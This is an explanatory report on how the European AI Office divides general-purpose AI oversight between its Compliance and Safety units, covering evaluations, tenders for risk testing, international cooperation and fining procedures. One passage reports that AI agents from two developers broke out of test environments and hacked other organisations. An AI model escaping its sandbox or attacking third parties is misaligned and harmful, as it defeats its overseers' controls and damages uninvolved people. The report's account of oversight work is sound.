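# How the European AI Office divides general-purpose AI work between its compliance unit and its safety unit

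## The AI Office, its two units and their assigned tasks

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that implements the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. It belongs to the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). Two of its units, AI Regulation and Compliance (unit A2, the Compliance unit) and AI Safety (unit A3, the Safety unit), share the work on these models.

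The AI Act does not mention either unit. It gives the powers to the Commission, which decides how its own staff share the work. Anyone who wants to know which unit does what has to piece it together from official announcements, vacancy notices and what officials have done so far.

### General-purpose models, systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks competently and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, whether anyone can download it or customers reach it through a paid service. It excludes models still in research or prototyping before market release.

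Providers of some of these models have heavier duties because the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. It must come specifically from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable damage to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

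Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the legislators added computing power as a proxy in Article 51 of the Act. The Commission presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, to train it. A provider may argue that its model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model trained with less computing power.

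Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 adds detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which amended the Act, notes that such codes "have limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore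 still find a signatory in breach.

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the Commission can now demand information and documents from a provider, access a model to evaluate it, require the provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

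### A function of the Commission

Neither unit holds any of those four powers and, strictly speaking, neither does the AI Office. Article 3 defines the Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement and supervise the rules, and adds that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. Under Article 88, which Springlex reproduces in *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), only the Commission may supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. It must entrust the practical work to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission", so it remains free to organise the Office internally as it sees fit.

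The European Commission set up the Office before the Act was final. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) lists the Office's tasks, including developing tools and benchmarks to evaluate models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible infringements, but does not name any units. In infringement cases, the Office's role includes assisting "in the preparation of decisions of the Commission", which means that officials draft the decisions and the Commission adopts them.

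It is fairly safe to infer that a request, an order or a fine is legally an act of the Commission whichever unit drafted it, so a company would have little to gain from arguing that the wrong unit had handled its case. The Commission can presumably also move a task from one unit to the other without a change in the law.

The AI Office is largely an older directorate under a new name. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) described the change as a restructuring of DG CONNECT's former Department A, and the civil society group CAIDP Europe, in *EU AI Office* (2024), called it a "slight adaptation" of the directorate for AI and digital industry. The Office started with five units. By May 2026, the European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed six, including a new unit for AI in health and life science.

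The AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change this position. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) stresses how far it expands the AI Office's enforcement powers. In new Articles 75a to 75d, the Parliament and the Council gave "the AI Office" powers to inspect premises, accept binding commitments and fine companies over certain AI systems (finished applications, not the models underneath them). But they left the definition of the AI Office in Article 3 unchanged, so these powers also belong to the Commission. The drafters used the two names interchangeably, making the Commission responsible in the recitals for checking some high-risk systems before they reach the market, but giving the same task to the AI Office in the corresponding article. The new articles do not divide the work between units.

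### What the Commission has written about the two units

The Commission first described the units on 29 May 2024, in the press release *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024). According to the version EUbusiness published as *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Compliance unit would coordinate the regulatory approach, "contribute to investigations and possible infringements" and administer sanctions. The Safety unit would identify the systemic risks of very capable models, look for ways to reduce them, and work on approaches to evaluation and testing.

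This appears to divide the work by profession, between lawyers and scientists. It was still a plan at that point, because the reorganisation did not take effect until 16 June and the AI Act did not take effect until 1 August of that year. The word "contribute" allowed for the possibility that someone else would also take part in an investigation, though the Commission did not name anyone.

Half a year later, the division of work had already changed. On 12 December 2024 the European Commission announced two recruitment calls in its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). The call for legal officers, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024), describes each unit in one sentence. The Compliance unit ensures "a coherent application and enforcement of the AI Act across the EU". The Safety unit covers the technological side of AI safety, but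 it is also responsible for "implementing rules on general-purpose AI models" and contributes to the Office's international outreach. Sanctions no longer appear in either description. The new lawyers would investigate possible infringements in "multi-disciplinary case-teams", which the Commission did not assign to a particular unit.

The fullest account of the Compliance unit comes from a May 2025 notice in which the European Commission (2025) sought a team leader for the unit. The unit's mission is the uniform application of the whole Act. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models "together with unit A.3", and the notice lists only one specific contribution to that joint work, facilitating the drafting of the Code of Practice. At that point the Code did not yet exist and the duties it covers did not yet apply.

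By August 2025 both had changed, and the description of the Safety unit published that month focuses much more on enforcement. In a notice for an administrative agent, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the Safety unit develops testing protocols, assesses the capabilities and risks of models and works directly with leading providers on compliance. The unit also monitors compliance with the Code of Practice, "prepares Commission decisions to request documentation and information" and prepares other enforcement measures, such as investigating possible violations. It responds to alerts about systemic risks from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office.

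That is a considerable change from the May 2024 announcement. Preparing a formal Commission decision is legal and procedural work, which a reader in 2024 would have expected the Compliance unit to do. The wording is limited evidence, because it comes from a vacancy notice for a support post, and whoever drafts such a notice has some reason to make the unit's mission sound broad to attract applicants. Still, the duties of the post fit the description. The recruit would help with registry functions and with filing documents related to enforcement, which suggests that the Safety unit keeps its own enforcement files.

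The notices of July 2026, published as the powers were about to take effect, make the division between the units harder to see. One of them, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), is a joint call for both units, with some 40 enforcement posts planned for 2027. It lists four profiles (technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals) but assigns none of them to a unit. Placement depends on the candidate's strengths and on "the evolving needs of the AI Office". A technology specialist might evaluate models and also investigate infringements in a case team, sometimes jointly with member states.

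In a separate notice for a legal officer in the Compliance unit, the European Commission (2026) lists compliance assessments, legal advice on procedure and substance, and support for investigations, again in multidisciplinary case teams. The Compliance unit therefore still has a role in investigations, a year after the Safety unit's notice included one too. The case teams probably draw on both units, although this is not stated in either notice.

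Both 2026 notices open by describing the AI Office as a whole and omit the missions of the individual units, so the most detailed official statements of the split date from 2025, before anyone had used the enforcement powers. The press now describes the split more simply. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, presented one unit as responsible for regulation and compliance and the other as concerned with how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. This description matches the units' names and the 2024 plan but omits the Safety unit's part in preparing enforcement decisions.

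### The tasks side by side

The table below combines these descriptions. A dash means that the Commission did not assign the task to that unit in the announcement or the notices, though the unit may still work on it.

| Task | Compliance unit (A2) | Safety unit (A3) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing and enforcing the rules on general-purpose models overall | Yes | Yes | European Commission, May 2025 |
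| Facilitating the drafting of the Code of Practice | Yes | — | European Commission, May 2025 |
| Monitoring compliance with the Code of Practice | — | Yes | European Commission, August 2025 |
| Identifying systemic risks and ways to reduce them | — | Yes | EUbusiness, May 2024 |
| Developing tests and assessing models | — | Yes | European Commission, August 2025 |
| Preparing decisions to request information | — | Yes | European Commission, August 2025 |
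| Investigating possible infringements | Yes | Yes | European Commission, July 2026 (A2); European Commission, August 2025 (A3) |
| Administering sanctions | Yes | — | EUbusiness, May 2024 |
| Setting up the Scientific Panel | Yes | — | European Commission, May 2025 |
| Responding to the Scientific Panel's alerts | — | Yes | European Commission, August 2025 |
| International work | Yes | Yes | European Commission, May 2025 (A2); European Commission, August 2025 (A3) |
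| Secretariat of the AI Board | Yes | — | European Commission, May 2025 |
| High-risk AI systems and technical standards | Yes | — | European Commission, May 2025 |

In the rows on the Code of Practice and the Scientific Panel, the Compliance unit helps to create the instrument and the Safety unit then uses it in dealing with companies. The law does not require this arrangement. Article 89, which Springlex reproduces in *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers adhere to approved codes but does not specify a unit. Only the notice of August 2025 assigns that job to the Safety unit.

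The row on sanctions has the weakest support, a single phrase from 2024 that none of the later notices repeat. Only the Commission can adopt a fine, so "administering" sanctions presumably means running the procedure that leads to one. The Compliance unit's lawyers are the obvious people to do that, but this is a guess from their job descriptions, and no public case has yet confirmed or contradicted it.

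Both units have international tasks. The Compliance unit contributes to the work of the OECD and the Council of Europe, while the Safety unit represents the EU in international AI safety initiatives.

### The Compliance unit's other work

The tasks in the bottom two rows of the table make up a large part of the Compliance unit's workload and do not appear in the Safety unit's notice. Outside its rules on general-purpose models, much of the AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, which are applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment or in regulated products such as medical devices. National authorities do most of the supervision of these systems, and the Compliance unit's job is to make sure the rules are applied uniformly across 27 countries. It provides the secretariat of the AI Board, the body of member state representatives that advises on applying the Act, and follows the writing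 of technical standards. It also manages the AI Act Service Desk and the AI Pact, a scheme that helps companies prepare for the rules. In addition, it coordinates the budget and staff of the whole AI Office.

Some of this work is far removed from advanced AI models. For example, in May 2025 the Commission sought a team leader who would lead sub-groups of the AI Board on standards and on the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law, and would deal with European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. It asked for at least five years of work with product safety legislation but did not ask for any experience with general-purpose models.

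This side of the work will not shrink soon. The AI Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the meantime, the Commission has to produce guidelines for makers of such products by 1 August 2027, legal acts that reduce duplicate requirements by 2 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus leaves open who will write them. Most of this work will probably fall to the Compliance unit, which coordinates the Commission's guidance and implementing legislation under the Act, while the AI Office handles its first enforcement matters against model providers.

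## Testing models and working with foreign AI safety institutes

### Evaluations and other tests

An advanced AI model may be tested by its developer, a government institute and the AI Office. Only the AI Office's tests are evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act, and they differ mainly in that the company cannot refuse them. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a provider that fails to grant it.

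Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models themselves, but they choose the methods and report their own results. The AI Office is exploring a larger role for outside evaluators in this work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be. The Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invited proposals for another workshop, in January 2027, on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators spend an extended period with employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office wants to know how long such access should last, what the evaluators may publish and whether a regulator should grade them. Their work would not be an Article 92 evaluation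 unless the Commission itself appointed them.

AI safety institutes test models with the developers' consent. The best known, the UK's AI Security Institute, had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, according to the Oxford policy brief *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The AI Office had not evaluated any by then. The UK institute has no rules to enforce, so a worrying result has no legal consequences for the company.

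### How an evaluation works

The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds. It may check whether the provider of any such model complies with the Act, but only if it has first requested information under Article 91 and received too little. It may also investigate systemic risks, without an earlier request, but only in models with systemic risk. Article 92 gives one example of a trigger for this second kind of evaluation, a "qualified alert" (a formal warning from the Scientific Panel), but the words "in particular" leave room for others, such as a serious incident.

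In October 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In early December it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the replies leave gaps, the Commission can evaluate the models on the first ground. It could also rely on the systemic-risk ground without waiting for better answers.

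Next, the AI Office must consult the AI Board. Article 92 does not require the Board's consent, so member states can object to an evaluation but apparently cannot block it. Before asking for access, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This could save both sides trouble if the provider's explanations settle the matter.

The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the technical details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission makes the request in a formal decision that specifies what the provider must give access to and how, and it can set minimum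 connection speeds.

This access can go far beyond what a paying customer gets. It can include:

- the source code and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system during a test, which evaluators may inspect and modify;
- any access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions in its logs and train its next model to answer them.

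Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, which appear only in the implementing regulation. A provider might argue that the Commission expanded its own powers by adding them. That argument looks weak because Article 92 also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools", but no court has yet ruled on it.

The Commission may use independent experts to do the evaluation. It can find them through an open call, pick them from a standing list that it compiled after such a call, or hire them through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It also has to check the expert's information security.

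A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. A stricter rule would have been hard to apply, since organisations with the skills to test advanced models tend to sell their services to the companies that build them. The provider may raise concerns about an expert's independence, and the Commission may end the appointment on this ground if those objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

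The independence rules mainly concern ties to AI companies. If a panel member supported an alert about a model, these rules do not prevent the Commission from later appointing that member to test it. The provider might reasonably object that the member had already formed an opinion.

The Commission can use the result of an evaluation as evidence to support a fine or an order to the provider. Such an order may go as far as restricting the model's availability. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation sets a pass mark or requires the Commission to publish a report on the evaluation.

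### Which unit handles each step

The table matches these steps to units, using the tasks listed in the Commission's vacancy notices. The Safety unit's notice of August 2025 directly covers handling alerts and testing. The other matches are inferences.

| Step | Likely unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a provider's answers are sufficient | Safety unit (A3) | It prepares requests for information and monitors compliance with the Code of Practice |
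| Responding to a Scientific Panel alert | Safety unit (A3) | Its notice includes this task |
| Consulting the AI Board | Compliance unit (A2) | It provides the Board's secretariat |
| Holding a structured dialogue | Safety unit (A3) | It works directly with leading providers on compliance |
| Drafting the access decision | Safety unit (A3), perhaps with lawyers from the Compliance unit (A2) | A3 prepares similar decisions; A2 gives legal advice on procedure |
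| Choosing independent experts | Unclear | A2 set up the Scientific Panel; A3 knows what skills a test requires |
| Running the tests | Safety unit (A3) | It develops testing protocols and assesses models |

An evaluation therefore appears to pass through both units, with the Safety unit doing most of the work. The Compliance unit's part may be small, because a secretariat can circulate papers and arrange meetings without judging whether a model needs testing. But if the AI Office sets up a joint case team for an evaluation, lawyers from the Compliance unit could be involved from the start.

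The Safety unit's staff are better suited to testing than the compliance unit's. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Safety unit employs over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### The Scientific Panel and the Lead Scientific Adviser

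Both units can draw on outside scientists. According to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, and its subjects include systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods. Its members could therefore influence an evaluation by advising on the method, raising the alert that leads to it, or carrying it out.

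The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In the same announcement, the Commission named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a post it had been trying to fill since 2024.

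*The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, quotes the original vacancy notice for the adviser. The adviser was to lead the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the whole Office and focus on testing and evaluating models "in close collaboration with the 'Safety Unit'". This wording suggests that the adviser works alongside the Safety unit rather than within it.

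The 2026 announcement describes the job more loosely. Abate will "support" the Office's scientific work, which includes innovation and adoption as well as testing. The looser wording may just be a press officer's choice. The announcement does not make clear whether he can overrule the Safety unit on, for example, the design of a test.

### Buying in expertise

The AI Office has also hired contractors to build much of its testing equipment. In July 2025 it opened a tender with money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and gave bidders until 25 August (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, an average of about €1.5 million for each of its six lots.

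Five lots cover one type of systemic risk each:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks;
2. cyber offence, meaning the use of AI to attack computer systems;
3. loss of control over AI;
4. harmful manipulation;
5. sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes.

The sixth lot is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

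In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission explicitly linked the work to its enforcement powers, including those under Article 92. Contractors on the first five lots start by holding workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model might cause a given type of harm and at what point the risk becomes too high. They then build tests for those scenarios, fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. The AI Office can also order more complex studies, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The contractors also brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques.

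At least two of the winning groups have announced their contracts. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year project on the first lot. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, works with SecureBio on biological threats and with SaferAI on risk modelling, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

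The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, together with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The plan includes a technical compliance toolkit and evaluations as needed.

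Both announcements date from February 2026, soon after the Technopolis project began, so they describe plans rather than results. Outsiders may not see many of the results later, because the Commission asked for new evaluation tools that it would keep private. This makes sense because a published test soon loses its value if developers can train their models on it, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the money has bought good tests.

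It is unclear whether the contractors will carry out Article 92 evaluations themselves. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to hire experts through procurement, so it could presumably use these contractors if they passed the independence check. Without a formal access decision, they would have to test models through ordinary public access or with the provider's cooperation. DG CONNECT's tender notice does not name a unit, but its subject matter suggests that the Safety unit will be the contractors' main contact.

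### Who represents the EU abroad

The Compliance unit is active at the OECD and the Council of Europe, where governments negotiate principles and legal rules, including a Council of Europe treaty on AI that the EU has signed. The safety initiatives assigned to the Safety unit deal more with the science of testing. The Commission's May 2024 plan for the AI Office also included an Adviser for International Affairs, separate from both units. The plan and the vacancy notices do not make clear how this adviser and the Safety unit divide contacts with foreign institutes.

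The institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The EU attended the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in 2024, and the network piloted joint testing that year. In July 2026 members met in Seoul, alongside a major machine-learning conference, to compare evaluation tools and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents. They also completed the network's first guidance document on good practice. Judging by the Safety unit's notice, it is the natural unit to take part in this work for the EU.

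In September 2026 the Commission went beyond shared methods and joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The EU already has compulsory testing under Article 92. If other countries gave their institutes similar powers, those institutes would become more like the AI Office and could probably exchange more with it, as the next part explains.

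### What the AI Office can share with the UK institute

The most detailed proposal for working with a foreign institute is the Oxford brief. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguished four levels of engagement between the AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute:

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Staff of both bodies solve a problem together | Developing standards, preparing for AI summits, joint testing |
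| Coordination | Each body adapts its work to fit the other's | Agreeing who evaluates which models, using comparable measures |
| Communication | They inform each other without expecting any change | Sharing incident reports and results of risk monitoring |
| Separation | Each body works alone | Tests that require sensitive information or deep access to a model |

They proposed that the two sides coordinate by each doing what it does best, with the UK institute leading on new testing methods and the AI Office standardising evaluations and building them into regulation. They also suggested that the two bodies sign a memorandum of understanding and pay for researchers to rotate between them.

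The brief places joint risk monitoring with unit A2, but the Commission's own descriptions make the Safety unit responsible for identifying systemic risks. The brief appeared in March 2025, before the more detailed notice for the Safety unit, and refers to the AI Office's "technical unit" as still to come. It may therefore name A2 because that unit was already working, or it may simply be mistaken.

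Conducting evaluations is harder to classify because it appears at all four levels. The brief was written before the Commission had any enforcement powers or detailed rules on evaluations, and the right level depends on what information would be shared. For example, if the AI Office tested a model with access to its weights and found that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the UK institute would want to know which weakness the testers had found and how they had found it.

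Article 78 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits what the AI Office could tell the UK institute. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information obtained under the Act, including source code. It may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The UK institute does not supervise companies or investigate breaches, so it probably does not qualify, even with such an arrangement. Article 78 does not affect the Commission's existing rights to issue warnings, so the Commission may be able to give a general warning about a danger, but sharing the evidence behind it would be harder.

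The implementing regulation also requires independent experts to keep what they learn confidential, so they could not pass it on to colleagues at an institute. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, the regulation generally bars it from disclosing documents containing business secrets, except through controlled access for the company's defence.

The AI Office can share its own methods more freely, because they do not come from a company. Thurnherr and colleagues listed evaluation tools among the things the two bodies could share. But the Commission's tender asked for tools that only it would have. Every additional user increases the risk of a leak, so the AI Office would still have to choose between helping a partner and protecting its tests.

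Much of the difficulty would disappear if the provider consented. A company that already gives the UK institute access to a model might let the institute and the AI Office compare results. However, the company would have reason to hesitate, because findings from a voluntary test could then reach a regulator with the power to fine it. The institute relies on such companies' goodwill for access, so it may be as reluctant to share as the AI Office is.

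Some knowledge will pass between governments in any case, because they hire the same specialists. Before joining the Commission's CBRN project, SecureBio won a contract to develop biological threat evaluations for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

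## Checking systemic-risk assessments, investigating and fining

The AI Office checks the risk assessments that providers of models with systemic risk must make, and it can use its formal powers if it is not satisfied. The Safety unit's published tasks cover most of the early steps, and legal work becomes more important in the later ones.

### What a provider has to assess

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice explains how to carry out the assessment, and it concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

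A signatory first writes a framework, which describes how the company will assess and manage systemic risks in general. It then takes five steps for each model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose. It must always consider four of them: CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
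3. It compares the results with limits set in its framework and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. It reduces any risk that is too high, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release, and protects the model against theft.
5. It describes all of this to the AI Office in a model report.

The work continues after release, because the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats testing as part of a model's whole life cycle. Signatories accept that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk. The standard therefore rises over time. A hacking test hard enough for the models of 2025 may reveal little about those of 2027, so the officials who read the reports have to keep up with the research.

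A template framework by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an idea of how much there is to check. It has sections on the testing team's qualifications, independent outside assessors, the people in the company responsible for each risk, and estimates of when the company's models will reach a higher tier of risk. An official can easily see whether a section is missing, but needs technical knowledge to judge whether an estimate is plausible.

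The third step is probably the hardest to check, since the company chooses its own limits. It could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the limits were too generous. The AI Office therefore has to assess the framework itself as well as whether the company followed it. A model does not need the Office's approval before release, so the Office may raise objections when the model already has many users.

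### Drafting the Code, monitoring it and advising signatories

The AI Office does three different jobs in connection with the Code, and the Commission has assigned only two of them to a unit.

The Compliance unit facilitated the drafting of the Code, according to its May 2025 vacancy notice, but outsiders did much of the writing. The European Commission explained at the time that the AI Office had appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, and that participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The Compliance unit will probably organise these reviews, though this is an inference from its role in the drafting.

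The Safety unit is responsible for monitoring whether companies follow the Code, according to its August 2025 notice. This matters because the Commission promised signatories in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that enforcement would focus on their adherence to the Code. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. They can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The Safety unit would presumably prepare those requests too.

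The third job is advising signatories on what the Code means in practice. This happens partly in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies can learn about risks by analysing the way people use a model after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). It also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to exceed its normal limits if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

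The same meeting also covered copyright. The AI Office presented a measure that requires signatories to help rights holders find out about their web crawlers, the programs that collect training data, and how these crawlers treat a website's instructions to stay away. CADE does not say which unit gave either presentation.

It is also unclear which unit checks the copyright and transparency chapters. The Safety unit's notice refers to the whole Code, which, read literally, includes them. But whether a company has a proper copyright policy is mainly a legal question, and the Compliance unit has more obvious expertise in it. The two units may well share this work. Monitoring the Code would not be enough for xAI, because the company has to prove its compliance on copyright and transparency by other means.

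Advising companies and enforcing the rules against them can interfere with each other. A company that followed the AI Office's advice in the Taskforce could cite that advice in its defence, and companies may speak less openly to officials who might later investigate them. But Taskforce meetings also give companies a chance to correct a misunderstanding before it leads to an infringement.

### From technical dialogue to fine

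The AI Office normally starts by discussing a provider's risk assessment informally, in what it calls a technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice". They began in the year before the enforcement powers took effect, and the Commission planned to continue or even intensify them afterwards. If the talks are not enough, the Commission may use its formal powers.

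The next step is usually a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for documents such as model reports and summaries of training data. Unlike in the informal talks, the company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows it to order the provider to comply with its duties, reduce the risk or, in the worst case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

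To impose a fine, the Commission must follow the procedure in its implementing regulation. It opens proceedings, although it may already have requested information or tested the model. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market even earlier if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. The Safety unit would be better placed to judge the danger, and the Compliance unit's lawyers to judge the apparent breach.

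The Commission then sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can now ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full versions, and they may not show them to the provider. The Commission does not share its internal documents, so even a provider under investigation may never learn how the two units divided the work on its case.

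The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure therefore sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, giving bad answers to a request for information, ignoring an order and refusing access for an evaluation.

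A model provider that withholds documents from the Commission faces the same maximum fine as one that neglects its risk assessment. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, shows that this figure comes from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. When setting the amount of a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement is and any commitments the provider has made, including those in the Code.

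The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose one, but the period restarts with each request for information or access and each invitation to a structured dialogue. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The table shows which unit's published tasks fit each stage. The Safety unit's notice explicitly mentions preparing requests for information and other enforcement measures. The other matches are partly or wholly inference.

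| Stage | Unit whose tasks fit | Who formally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Safety unit (A3), which works with leading providers on compliance | No formal decision |
| Request for information | Safety unit (A3) | Commission |
| Structured dialogue | Probably the Safety unit (A3) | Commission, if it makes commitments binding |
| Order to change or withdraw a model | Safety unit (A3), with legal advice from the Compliance unit (A2) | Commission |
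| Preliminary findings | Both, probably through a case team | Commission |
| Access to the file | Unclear: A2 advises on procedure, A3 appears to keep enforcement files | Commission |
| Fine | Compliance unit (A2), based only on the 2024 announcement | Commission, subject to review by the Court |

### The first requests for information

In August 2026, the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, a spokesman told Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

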